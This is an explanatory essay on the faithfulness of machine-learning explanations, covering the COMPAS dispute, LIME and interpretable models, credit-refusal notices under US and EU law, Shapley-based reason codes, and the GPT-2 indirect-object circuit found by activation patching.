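The remaining terms cover sex, other racial groups, the seriousness of the charge and whether the person offended again within two years. For a white man of 35 who faces a felony charge, has no prior offences and does not reoffend, the regression gives an 18% chance of a score above "low". For a black man with the same details, it gives 26%. The second figure is 45% higher (calculated from the published weights), which matches ProPublica's statement that black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score when the other factors were equal. For the violence score, the difference was 77%.

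In its news story, ProPublica wrote that the test had "isolated the effect of race" from criminal history, age and gender. As an explanation of COMPAS's behaviour, this would mean that changing only a defendant's race changes the score, which cannot happen if race is not an input. But COMPAS might still use answers that stand in for race, so that black and white defendants of the same age and with the same record get different scores. The regression seems to support this weaker claim, though this is disputed.

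### A surrogate that matches every score and is still wrong

A much simpler score shows what can go wrong. Suppose a score is 10 for anyone under 25 and 2 for everyone else. The data hold two people in group A, aged 20 and 40, and two in group B, both aged 30. An analyst who cannot see the rule fits this surrogate:

surrogate = 14 − 0.4 × age + 4 (if in group A)

| Case | Real score | Surrogate |
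|---|---|---|
| Age 20, group A | 10 | 10 |
| Age 40, group A | 2 | 2 |
| Age 30, group B (two people) | 2 | 2 |
| Age 30, moved from B to A | 2 | 6 |
| Age 20, moved from A to B | 10 | 6 |

The real score does not depend on group, but the surrogate, which has perfect fidelity on the data, is most naturally read as giving members of group A four extra points. The mistake comes from the assumption that the score falls by the same amount with every year of age. A straight line through the two members of group A gives 6 at age 30, and the members of group B score 2, so the surrogate accounts for the four-point difference with a group effect.

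The surrogate and the true rule both match the four records perfectly, so measuring fidelity on those records cannot reveal the surrogate's mistake. An intervention can reveal it. When a tester moves a 30-year-old from B to A, the surrogate's score rises to 6 but the real score stays at 2. ProPublica could not run a test like this on COMPAS because it had only the scores that defendants had already received.

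### How COMPAS depends on age

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, argue that something similar happened in the regression. Northpointe's guide for practitioners gives a formula in which each extra year of age lowers the raw score by the same amount. To check this, they looked at the lowest raw score at each age. These scores should belong to people with no record before their current arrest, for whom age is almost the only thing that affects the score. If the formula were right, the lowest scores would lie on a straight line when plotted against age.

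The raw violence score fell less steeply with age among older defendants. Each year of age lowered it by about 0.205 up to the age of 22, by 0.070 from then until about 34, and by only 0.026 after 48. ProPublica's regression used three age bands and treated everyone from 25 to 45 alike. Black defendants in the Broward data tend to be younger than white ones. If they are also younger within a band, the regression can attribute part of the effect of youth to race, as the surrogate in the example did with group A.

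The researchers then subtracted their estimate of the age effect and tried to predict the remainder of each score, with and without race as a feature. The most accurate of their four kinds of model, boosted decision trees, had a typical error of 0.521 on the general score without race and 0.506 with it. Rudin and her co-authors regard such differences as negligible, because for every model that used race they had another that did almost as well without it. But the error was slightly smaller with race in all eight of their comparisons, by roughly 2 to 3%. This is consistent with their hypothesis that COMPAS has "at most weak dependence on race" once age and criminal history are taken into account, which they say only the designers could verify.

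COMPAS may still be biased. The researchers had no data on the answers to its 12 questions about work and education or its 10 about drug use, which they expected to correlate with race. One question is how hard the defendant finds it to get a job above the minimum wage. After the researchers subtracted the effect of age from the score, criminal history explained surprisingly little of the remainder, so COMPAS may rely heavily on answers like these.

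The critics also had trouble describing models accurately. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018), an earlier version of the same paper, stated that ProPublica had assumed a straight-line effect of age. The published version corrects this to three age bands. Northpointe replied that the formula in its guide was an informal description for practitioners and left out transformations of the variables. It added that COMPAS counts arrests, while the researchers had counted charges. In *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) took the first point as a sign that they had been right about age. They then redid part of the analysis with arrests and found a somewhat clearer link between the score and criminal history.

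In ProPublica's defence, its regression correctly summarises the recorded scores. Among defendants who match on the factors in the regression, black defendants did get higher scores more often, whatever the cause. Rudin and her co-authors repeated the regression on slightly different data and also found a large weight for race. ProPublica's best-known figures are counts rather than results from a surrogate model, so a mistake about age bands would not affect them. Among people who did not reoffend within two years, 45% of black defendants had received a medium or high score, compared with 23% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, 48% of white defendants had received a low score, compared with 28% of black defendants.

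Rudin and her co-authors object that a score based on age alone would be just as "unfair" by this measure. That may be true, but it is an objection to the measure. Error rates can show which defendants a score's mistakes harm without showing why the score makes them. Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejects the charge of racial bias and criticises "misspecified regression models". Outsiders could examine these models only because ProPublica had published its data and code, as Rudin and her co-authors acknowledge, while Northpointe had not published its formula.

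### LIME

Someone who can run a model on new cases can avoid the problem in the four-person example by choosing cases in which age and group vary separately. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), introduced in 2016, does this automatically. It explains one output at a time and needs no access to the model's internals. For example, the same simple score gives a 24-year-old in group A a 10. A small version of LIME would explain that output as follows.

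1. Perturb the case by making altered copies of it. Here the copies are aged 22, 24 and 26, with one of each age in each group.
2. Query the model on every copy. It returns 10 at ages 22 and 24, and 2 at age 26.
3. Weight each copy by its nearness to the original. Suppose the copies aged 24 count fully and the others count half.
4. Fit a simple surrogate, usually a weighted sum of a few features, to the copies.

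In symbols, *f* is the model, *z* is a copy and π(*z*) is the copy's weight. LIME looks for the surrogate *g* with the smallest total error

Σ π(*z*) × [*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*)]²

with a preference for surrogates that use few features. For the six copies above, the answer is

*g* = 8 − 2 × (age − 24)

and the weight for group is zero. This time the surrogate is right that group doesn't matter, because the copies include both groups at every age. The user reads the fitted weights as feature attributions, which Shapley values can also supply.

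A surrogate has high local fidelity if it agrees with the model on inputs near the case being explained, and high global fidelity if it agrees over the whole range of inputs. ProPublica's regression was a global surrogate. LIME is designed only for local fidelity, and its surrogates can fail completely far from the case they were built to explain. The surrogate above gives a 40-year-old a score of −24, although the model's score is 2. If we ran LIME again for the 40-year-old, using copies aged 38, 40 and 42, every copy would score 2, so age would get a weight of zero.

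LIME therefore shows age as very important for one person and irrelevant for the other. Each explanation describes the model's behaviour near that person reasonably well, but neither shows the cut-off at 25. The 24-year-old may wrongly conclude that each birthday will lower the score by two points, when the next will lower it by eight and later ones will not change it.

The result also depends on what counts as near. With copies aged 19, 24 and 29 and the same weights as before, the effect of age shrinks from −2 to −0.8 points per year, although neither the model nor the person has changed. The altered copies can also be as unnatural as photographs with erased pixels. If LIME varies age and criminal record separately, it may run the model on an 18-year-old with 20 convictions, and that score will influence the explanation of a far more ordinary case.

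### The argument for doing without surrogates

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that courts and hospitals should give up on such methods. "Explanations must be wrong," she writes. If a simple surrogate were completely faithful to a black box, it would compute the same thing, and people could use it instead. If they still need the black box, the surrogate must differ from it somewhere. If the two agree on 90% of cases, Rudin says, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and a user who can't tell which ones has no reason to trust any of them.

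The problem can be worse than this arithmetic suggests, because a surrogate can give the right output for a false reason, as the one with the group effect did for all four people. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts arrests from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race, so a surrogate could imitate the model quite well by predicting arrest for black people. She wants researchers to call such surrogates "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations.

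Her alternative is an interpretable model, one whose form is restricted so that people can follow it. Rudin says that when the data are a table of meaningful features, such as age and number of past crimes, simple and complex models usually perform about equally well, although many engineers assume that interpretable models are less accurate. She worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, where the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Her team gained much more by reading the results, finding mistakes in the data and correcting them. She says she has not yet met a high-stakes problem that required a black box, though she allows that there may be some.

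CORELS, an algorithm that searches for short lists of if-then rules, found a three-rule model for predicting recidivism that Rudin says is as accurate as COMPAS. Rudin and colleagues quote one model it produced, which predicts an arrest if the person is a man aged 19 or 20, or is aged 21 or 22 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences at any age. They do not recommend using this model, but point out that anyone can read it and object, for instance, to its use of sex.

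A readable formula also makes errors easier to find and challenge. Rudin and colleagues describe Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner who was denied parole after someone entered wrong information into his COMPAS form. He later found the mistake but couldn't show that it had affected his score, because the formula was secret. Rudin calculates that with more than 130 entries and an error rate of 1%, over half of all forms will contain a mistake. The risk to any single score is lower. The violence score uses at most 26 of the entries, as she and her co-authors later noted, and at the same error rate about 23% of forms would have a mistake in one of those.

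COMPAS is an odd example for an argument about complexity, since it may be quite simple. In its reply to the researchers, Northpointe described it as a logistic regression on a small set of transformed variables. If so, the formula is already a completely faithful and fairly readable explanation, and publishing it would settle most of the dispute about race. Deep neural networks are harder to explain, because their owners can publish every parameter without anyone understanding how the networks produce their outputs.

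*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a position paper, applies Rudin's argument to deep networks and large language models. It builds the argument into its definitions. If a second model used to explain a black box were completely faithful to it, the first model would no longer be a black box and would need no explaining. So the second model is "either unfaithful, or its faithfulness is unknown". The paper does not recommend interpretable models, which are outside its scope. It proposes that experts certify a system by checking its predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, without trying to explain it to users.

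The argument works only for explanations that are also simple, because a printout of every parameter would be completely faithful and the neural network would still be a black box. Simple explanations must go wrong on some inputs, as Jacovi and Goldberg also held, but the argument does not establish how many inputs or whether they include the case at hand. A tester who can query the model can find out more about both. An explanation's faithfulness can also become known later, as it did when the 30-year-old changed groups.

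Not every explanation is meant to cover every input. "If you had been 26 instead of 24, your score would have been 2" is true of the simple score, but it describes only a small part of the model. A surrogate is easy to refute because it makes a prediction for everyone. A narrower explanation can be completely accurate, although a defendant may need to know more.

### Idealisation, and interpretability as a claim

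A reply from the philosophy of science is that explanations don't have to be accurate throughout. Scientists understand the world through idealised models, which contain deliberate falsehoods. The ideal gas law treats molecules as points that do not attract one another, but it still helps explain why a sealed can may burst in a fire. On this view, LIME's surrogate is an idealised model of the black box. It can help people understand the black box even if it sometimes gives different answers or computes them in a different way.

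This answers the claim that a surrogate is useless because it is wrong somewhere, but it doesn't show that any particular surrogate is good enough. Physicists know which assumptions of the gas law are false and roughly when that begins to matter, whereas a defendant who sees a LIME explanation knows neither. Whether a surrogate is good enough also depends on what it gets wrong. The surrogate with the group effect would serve a clerk who only wants to reproduce the four scores in the example, but it would mislead someone who wants to know whether the score treats the groups differently, because it is false on that point.

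Replying to Rudin's alternative, Jacovi and Goldberg warn that "inherently interpretable" is a claim about a model, and that researchers should test it with the same methods they use on explanations made afterwards. Their example is attention, which some researchers had treated as a built-in explanation until the experiments with altered weights cast doubt on it. The warning matters little for a list of three rules, because the rules are the entire computation and anyone can carry them out by hand, but it matters more as models grow. Rudin describes a spectrum, from models that people can understand completely to models with only a light restriction, such as a score that must never fall when a certain input rises. Someone told that a model of the second kind is interpretable learns little about how much of it people can follow.

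A readable model can also hide problems in its data. In a commentary on the COMPAS paper, Alexandra Chouldechova of Carnegie Mellon University objected that bias from unrepresentative data may be no easier to detect in a simple model than in a black box. Rudin and colleagues disagree, and suggest that ProPublica might never have investigated COMPAS if everyone had known that it was a simple function of age and criminal history. But a rule that counts prior arrests looks the same whether or not the police arrest one group more readily than another. The rule faithfully describes how the model works, but people would need other information to learn what the arrest counts mean.

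### Interpretable language models

Rudin's evidence comes largely from tables with meaningful columns. Language models are a much harder test of her position, because no known short list of rules can write a paragraph. Madsen and colleagues attempt a compromise in Steerling-8B, the language model that learns to restore masked words. They leave most of its large neural network unrestricted and restrict only the last stage.

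The design extends an earlier one called a concept bottleneck. In a spam filter with a bottleneck, one part of the network would process the message and give a number to each of several named concepts, such as "asks for money" or "threatens a deadline". A second part would take only those numbers as input and add them up, with weights, to get the spam score. People can read the second part like a small regression, but the first part can be as opaque as any other network.

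A language model needs far more concepts than a spam filter. Steerling-8B's developers built a system that collected descriptive tags from millions of documents, merged them into more than 33,000 concepts and used these to label over a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text. A concept module sits between the main network and the final layer, which scores the possible words. Because the module's contributions add up, the developers can split each word's score exactly into amounts due to different concepts. Some of the score comes from unnamed concepts that the model learned without labels, and some from a remainder that passes through no concept.

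The developers' main result is that the concept module made performance slightly worse, by an amount that did not grow with scale. They found this by training series of smaller models with and without the module, over a thousandfold range of computing power. Larger models also predicted the labelled concepts more accurately, and more of each prediction went through concepts and less through the remainder. Steerling-8B itself came within about 10% of the average benchmark results of open models of similar size. Those models had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power, so the comparison between the smaller models is better evidence of how interpretability alone affects performance. The developers made all of these measurements themselves.

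They count against the assumption that interpretability must become harder to achieve as language models grow. They are weaker evidence that the explanations are faithful. The model's last step is an exact sum, so explaining it doesn't require a surrogate that might give a different result. But a label such as "legal advice" is still a claim about what a concept does, and it could be wrong or too narrow. Users can test the label by turning the concept up or down and checking whether the text changes as the label suggests. If it does, they have learned how the concept affects the output, but the exact sum doesn't explain why the main network activated that concept for a particular prompt.

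## Telling a rejected applicant why credit was refused

Defendants who want to know why COMPAS rated them high risk have had to rely on outsiders' reconstructions. Credit applicants in the United States are in a stronger position, because a lender that rejects them must by law give its reasons. It does this in an adverse action notice, a short document that either lists the "principal reasons" for the refusal or tells applicants that they can ask for them. The lender can run its own model on any input, so it doesn't have ProPublica's problems with access. But it has to decide what a list of two or three reasons means as a description of the model, and the standard measures of faithfulness give conflicting answers.

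### The duty to give reasons

The duty dates from 1976, when Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and Regulation B sets out the details. As Shanklin and colleagues point out, the regulation's official interpretation in effect requires the reasons to be faithful. They must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring system may cite only factors that the system scored, and may not leave out a principal one. But it need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and it can choose its own method of selecting reasons. For example, it can pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average, either for people at or slightly above the passing score or for all applicants.

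The notices have two main purposes. Congress expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain themselves, but this works only if the explanations are true. Otherwise a lender could refuse people because of their race and cite a harmless reason, much like those in the substitute rules from Lakkaraju and Bastani's bail experiment. Notices should also show applicants where they fell short, so that they can improve their finances or correct a mistake in their records.

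The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, stated in circulars issued in 2022 and 2023 that the duty applied in full to decisions made by complex algorithms. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2023) dealt with lenders that tick a reason on the agency's sample form that does not accurately describe why their model refused someone. The agency withdrew these circulars in 2025, along with much of its other guidance, and amended Regulation B in April 2026.

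The amendments took effect on 21 July, according to Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026). They remove the provisions that supported disparate-impact claims, in which a neutral-looking policy harms one group more than others, and change the rules on discouraging applicants and on special credit programmes. They do not change the notice requirement, as Shanklin and colleagues note, and lenders still may not treat people differently because of a protected characteristic. Lenders have therefore lost some official guidance about complex models, but they must still give accurate reasons.

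### The European right to an explanation

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman, called CK in the judgment, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain facts about her equal weight, and the score it disclosed suggested that her credit was very good. Even if the agency's account accurately described the disclosed score, it did not explain the assessment that led to the refusal.

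The Court ruled that CK could require the agency to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because she could not be expected to follow either. The explanation must let her understand which of her data the agency used. For a credit profile, the Austrian court could accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result. The explanation is meant to let people understand and challenge the decision, according to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

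CK would still have trouble checking such an explanation herself. An expert in the Austrian case had recommended giving her the formula, her value for each factor and a list of other scores the agency had calculated by the same rule. The CJEU did not adopt this recommendation as the minimum. But if a company claims that the necessary information is a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the applicant may see. National law cannot rule out disclosure in advance.

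This right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, which can include a score from an outside agency. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Court held in 2023 that such a score counts as an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers most of the systems that the Act lists as high-risk, including those that assess creditworthiness, but only where other EU law does not already provide the right. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amending law had moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and to 2 August 2028 for other high-risk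 systems. Article 86 is not one of those duties, but it applies only to systems classed as high-risk, so applicants may be unable to rely on it before December 2027.

| Law | What the explanation must be true of |
|---|---|
| Regulation B (US) | The factors that the lender actually considered or scored, including every principal one |
| GDPR, as the CJEU interprets it | The procedure and principles that the company actually applied to the person's data |
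| AI Act, Article 86 | The AI system's role in the decision, and the decision's main elements |

Regulation B requires the least detail, since a list of factors alone satisfies it. Such a list explains the model's behaviour, and a tester can check it by changing the application and running the model again.

### Three measures that disagree

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness, applied earlier to the words of the raffle message, also work for loan applications. A credit model usually needs a value for every feature, so the tester replaces features with reference values, such as those of an approved applicant, instead of deleting them. Let *s*(*x*) be the model's score in favour of refusing application *x*. Sufficiency is the drop in *s*(*x*) when the tester replaces every feature except those named in the notice, and is ideally near zero. Comprehensiveness is the drop when the tester replaces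 only the named features, and is ideally high.

Suppose an applicant has recently missed a payment and has used up nearly all her available credit. The refusal score is 0.9 if she has either problem or both, and 0.1 if she has neither. A notice that names only the missed payment therefore gets zero for both sufficiency and comprehensiveness, as in the "prize" and "winner" example. Zero is a perfect score for sufficiency but a poor one for comprehensiveness. Both scores are correct, because the missed payment was enough for a refusal, but she would have been refused without it.

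Infidelity is a measure for explanations that give every feature a numerical score. It treats the scores as predictions of what will happen when the input changes:

infidelity = average of (φ · *I* − [*s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* − *I*)])²

Here *I* lists how much the tester subtracts from each feature. The product φ · *I* is the drop in the model's score that the explanation predicts. It multiplies the score the explanation gives each feature by the amount subtracted from that feature, then adds up the results. The expression in square brackets is the actual drop. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual drops, so lower is better.

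The result depends on which changes the tester tries. If the tester removes the applicant's two problems one at a time, the refusal score doesn't change, so an explanation that gives both problems a score of zero, implying that neither matters, has perfect infidelity. If the tester also removes both together, the same explanation predicts no change, but the refusal score drops by 0.8.

Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of these three measures can conflict. Their proof uses an artificial model that gives a total score of 20 when all four of its features are present. Removing the features one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The table compares three explanations of this score, each of which names the two features with the highest attributions.

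| Explanation | Attributions for features 1 to 4 | Features named | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation does best on one measure. A predicts exactly how removing any single feature changes the score, but the two features it names produce a score of only 1 by themselves. C names the two features that matter least when removed one at a time, yet removing both eliminates 19 of the 20 points. The measures disagree here because the features interact strongly. In a model that added up a fixed amount for each feature, A would do best on all three measures. The example doesn't show how often the measures disagree for real lenders' models.

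### How Wells Fargo researchers choose the reasons

To automate its notices, a bank needs a rule for choosing the reasons. Nair, Feng and colleagues proposed one at the US bank Wells Fargo in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), and the bank later filed a patent application for it. Their method compares the rejected applicant with a reference profile that the model would approve, and divides the difference in score among the features. The features with the largest shares become the reasons. The scores are the log-odds of default, and ProPublica's regression also used a log-odds scale.

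For a model that adds up a separate contribution from each feature, dividing the difference is easy. If features interact, the effect of changing one depends on whether the others have already changed. Nair and colleagues handle this with Shapley values. For two features, let *f*(*D*, *A*) be the score with the declined applicant's value for the first feature and the approved profile's value for the second. The first feature's share is

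½ × {[*f*(*D*, *D*) − *f*(*A*, *D*)] + [*f*(*D*, *A*) − *f*(*A*, *A*)]}

The first square bracket is the effect of the first feature when the second has the applicant's value, and the other is its effect when the second has the approved profile's value. The share is the average of the two. For *K* features, the general formula is

φₖ = Σ [|*S*|! × (*K* − |*S*| − 1)! / *K*!] × [*v*(*S* with *k*) − *v*(*S*)]

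where the sum covers every set *S* of features that leaves out *k*, |*S*| is the number of features in the set, and *v*(*S*) is the model's score when the features in *S* have the applicant's values and the rest have the approved profile's. The fraction in front is the proportion of all possible orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *k*. So a feature's share is the average effect of switching it from the approved value to the applicant's, over every order in which the features could switch. The shares always add up to the whole difference. This version of the Shapley value, called B-Shap, needs 2ᴷ runs of the model, which Nair and colleagues consider practical for up to about 20 features.

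They demonstrated the method on a neural network trained on simulated credit records. Credit was refused when the predicted chance of default was above 25%. One rejected applicant had a predicted chance of default of 29.4%, compared with 1.6% for the approved profile. The difference in log-odds was 3.24, of which a short credit history accounted for 59.5% and three recent credit inquiries for 31.2%. (An inquiry is a lender's check of an applicant's credit record.) The notice would therefore name the short history and the inquiries.

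The approved profile was far safer than the bank required. The applicant was only about 0.22 above the cut-off on the log-odds scale (calculated from the published figures), or 7% of the difference that the method explained. The reasons show why she scored worse than an excellent customer, but she probably wants to know why she just missed approval. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the reference profile should be close to the cut-off, because the notice should explain the refusal and help the applicant qualify. Regulation B's first example supports this, since it uses people at or slightly above the passing score. Nair and colleagues' method allows such a reference, although their demonstration does not use one.

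Even when a lender chooses references near the cut-off, the main reason for refusal can depend on which ones it chooses. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) describes a simulated applicant who had a recent serious delinquency (a badly overdue payment) and was using 53% of her available credit. Her main problem was the delinquency when she was compared with a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed. It was her use of credit when she was compared with those whose payment histories were more like hers, because they used only 27% on average. Both comparisons seem reasonable under Regulation B, so a lender using the same model could send her either of two different notices and defend its accuracy.

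The method also needs a rule for handling features missing from *S*. Nair and colleagues give each missing feature the approved profile's value. A different version of the Shapley value averages the model's score over people who share the applicant's values for the features in *S*. Sarpong and Commey explain that the two approaches generally give different results when features are correlated. Suppose a model scores people only on their debts, but debts are higher in some postcodes than in others. Knowing someone's postcode then changes their expected score, so the second approach attributes part of the refusal to postcode. A notice that cited postcode would name a factor that the lender never scored, which Regulation B forbids.

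Replacing features separately can also produce impossible applicants. If the applicant has two accounts that were 60 days overdue in the past six months, and the method replaces only her record of accounts that were 30 days overdue in the past year, it will score someone whose accounts were 60 days overdue but never 30 days overdue. Nair and colleagues therefore recommend grouping closely related features and replacing them together. For a second rejected applicant, grouping combined three measures of overdue debt into one factor that accounted for 75.7% of the difference. It also made the reasons clearer, because two of the top three would otherwise have been measures of overdue debt.

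They also recommend restricting the model so that, for example, more overdue accounts can never lower the predicted risk. Without this restriction, the method might faithfully report a reason that makes no sense to an applicant. In their simulation, the restricted network did slightly better on new data than an unrestricted one. But the demonstration shows how the method works and doesn't test whether its notices are faithful. The shares add up to the difference whichever reference the bank picks, so this sum is not evidence for any particular notice.

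### Reasons that leave out the best correction

In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, the notice fails the applicant even with a suitable reference. A short credit history and high utilisation (use of available credit) together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Overdue payments add 3 and recent inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors.

| Factor | Shapley share | Drop in log-odds if only this factor is corrected |
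|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |
| Overdue payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The Shapley formula divides the joint effect equally between the two factors that produce it, so a notice with two reasons names overdue payments and inquiries. But correcting either omitted factor would lower the score more than correcting either named one. If the applicant is 3.5 above the cut-off and the utilisation figure in her record is wrong, correcting it would get her the loan, but nothing in the notice would prompt her to check it.

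Naming the factors with the largest individual effects also fails in this example. The table below compares three possible notices using figures calculated from the example.

| Reasons named | Why a lender might choose them | Drop if both are corrected | Rise that the two cause on their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overdue payments and inquiries | Largest Shapley shares, and best sufficiency | 5.5 | 5.5 |
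| Short history and high utilisation | Largest drops when corrected singly | 4 | 4 |
| Overdue payments and high utilisation | Best comprehensiveness | 7 | 3 |

An applicant with a short history and high utilisation would gain no more from correcting both than from correcting just one. The third notice would help her most if she could correct both factors it names, though it would help her just as much if it named short history instead of high utilisation. But the two factors it names explain the least about how her score got so high, because high utilisation adds nothing without a short history.

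Individual effects can also mislead in the opposite way when either of two factors is enough on its own, as with the missed payment and the nearly exhausted credit. If the model adds a single penalty of 4 for a short history, high utilisation or both, a notice based on individual effects would omit the penalty for an applicant with both.

Shapley values do account for the penalty, and give each factor a share of 2. The shares were the same in the first example, where the factors had an effect only together. So someone who knows only that history and utilisation each have a share of 2 cannot tell whether the applicant needs to correct one or both. Sudjianto and Burakov prove a similar result for the information two features give about default. Shapley averaging gives each feature half of the total both when the features duplicate each other and when they are informative only in combination.

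### What a notice claims

Shanklin and colleagues conclude from disagreements like these that faithfulness is incompletely specified. Everyone agrees that an explanation must be accurate about the model, but a list of factors is not a definite claim. "High utilisation" could mean that utilisation was enough for a refusal, that the applicant would have been approved without it, or that it accounts for a large share of the difference from an approved customer. Each reading needs a different test, and only the purpose of the explanation can determine which reading is right.

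To show this, they write eight existing measures in a common form with three parts: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what response from the model counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, for example, differ in which features the tester replaces and in whether a large drop in the score counts for or against the explanation. Shanklin and colleagues also show that Nair and colleagues' method ranks notices exactly as one such measure would. Under that measure, a notice rates higher if replacing more of its named factors tends to go with a larger drop in the model's score. The bank's method for producing notices therefore already includes an unstated decision about what makes a notice faithful.

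The purpose of a notice supports using a reference near the cut-off, but it does not settle how to treat interactions. Dividing a joint effect among the factors avoids counting it twice, but helping applicants correct their records may require drawing attention to a factor whose share is small. Shanklin and colleagues leave this question open and offer no replacement for the Shapley ranking.

Their account explains the disagreements better than the idea that one measure is correct and the others are faulty. In the four-feature example, every measure calculated its own quantity without error, so better measurement would not have made them agree. But if the purpose determines the test, a lender can look at the results first and then describe the purpose to suit its notices. A good result would not mean much unless the lender chose the reference and the treatment of interactions in advance and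 published them.

A lender can make the explanation less ambiguous by telling applicants how different data would have changed the result, as the CJEU suggests. The lender can check a statement such as "With utilisation below 30%, we would have approved you" by running the model once. For the penalty, it could say that correcting the history or the utilisation alone would not have been enough, but correcting both would. Such statements still leave choices to the lender. Nair and colleagues point out that the smallest change that leads to approval differs between applicants, that the cut-off is based on estimates, and that people can change some things about their finances more easily than others.

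A notice can also be faithful to the model but misleading about the decision. Nair and colleagues mention that lending decisions are usually more complex than a single cut-off, and that a person may make them with the model's help. If a loan officer refuses someone because of something the model doesn't use, an accurate account of the model's score will give the wrong reason. Applicants may also read a notice as an explanation of what makes people default. Sudjianto and Burakov distinguish the causes of default from the reasons for a score. High utilisation may add a lot to an applicant's score even if it provides little information about whether she will repay beyond what a lender already knows from her payment history and recent inquiries.

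Shanklin and colleagues restrict their framework to tests that change the input and compare the model's scores, which excludes ROAR's retraining and any test that alters the model's internal parts. This weakens their conclusion that the measures share a single standard of accuracy and differ only in how they specify its details, because measures that all judge an explanation by the model's scores were likely to share a standard. The framework leaves out the view that a faithful explanation must describe the internal computation, which is a different standard.

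The restriction also matters for the notices' original purpose of discouraging discrimination. Two models could score every application identically even though one uses an applicant's address to estimate her race and the other uses it to look up local house prices. An examiner who tested a notice citing the address by changing only the input would reach the same verdict for either model. To tell the models apart, the examiner would have to intervene on their internal parts.

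## Finding the parts of a language model that complete a sentence

Researchers who have a model's parameters can intervene on its internal parts. The most studied example is in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 117 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. It predicts "Mary" as the next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Wang, Variengien and colleagues explained this prediction in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) with a circuit, a subset of a network's parts and connections that supposedly carries out one task. Their circuit consists of 26 parts called attention heads. They claim that some of these heads detect that "John" occurs twice, some make the model less likely to predict "John", and some copy "Mary" to the output.

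The task is called indirect object identification, because Mary is the indirect object of "gave". The researchers wrote 15 sentence templates and filled them with random names, places and objects. They measured performance by the logit difference, which is the right name's logit minus the other name's. A logit is the score the model gives a possible next word before it converts the scores into probabilities. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences. A difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

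### Attention heads and activation patching

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models. It keeps a list of numbers for each word of the text, which at first encodes only the word and its position. Twelve successive layers then add to each list. Each layer has 12 attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). At each word, an attention head computes weights over that word and the earlier ones, then adds a transformed mixture of those words' lists to the current word's list. The MLP processes each word's list separately. After the last layer, the model uses the list at the final word, "to", to score every possible next word. Information about "Mary" can reach that list only through attention heads.

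As in the older text classifiers, a high attention weight doesn't show that the model uses what the head passes on. Activation patching tests this by changing the head's output. For a single head, it works as follows:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and record the logit difference.
2. Run it on a corrupted sentence with the same grammar but three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Susan gave a drink to", and save the head's output.
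3. Run the model on the original sentence again, but replace the head's output with the saved one. The later layers compute as usual.
4. Compare the new logit difference with the first. If it has dropped a lot, the head was supplying information that the model needed to choose between the names.

Researchers can also patch in the opposite direction, from the original run into the corrupted one.

A change to one head affects every later part that uses its output, so a large effect may be indirect. Wang and colleagues therefore developed path patching, which lets the replaced output reach only a chosen destination and holds all other heads at their original values. They first found the heads that directly affected the final scores, then looked for the heads that influenced those, and continued back towards the input.

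### The algorithm attributed to the circuit

According to Wang and colleagues, the circuit finds the names that have already occurred, removes any that have occurred twice, and outputs the remaining name. They sorted the circuit's 26 heads into seven classes.

| Class | Heads | Claimed role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal that the name has occurred before |
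| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Induction heads | 4 | At the second "John", attend to the word after the first one and produce a similar signal |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | 4 | Carry the signal to the final word, where it lowers the name movers' attention to "John" |
| Name mover heads | 3 | At the final word, attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
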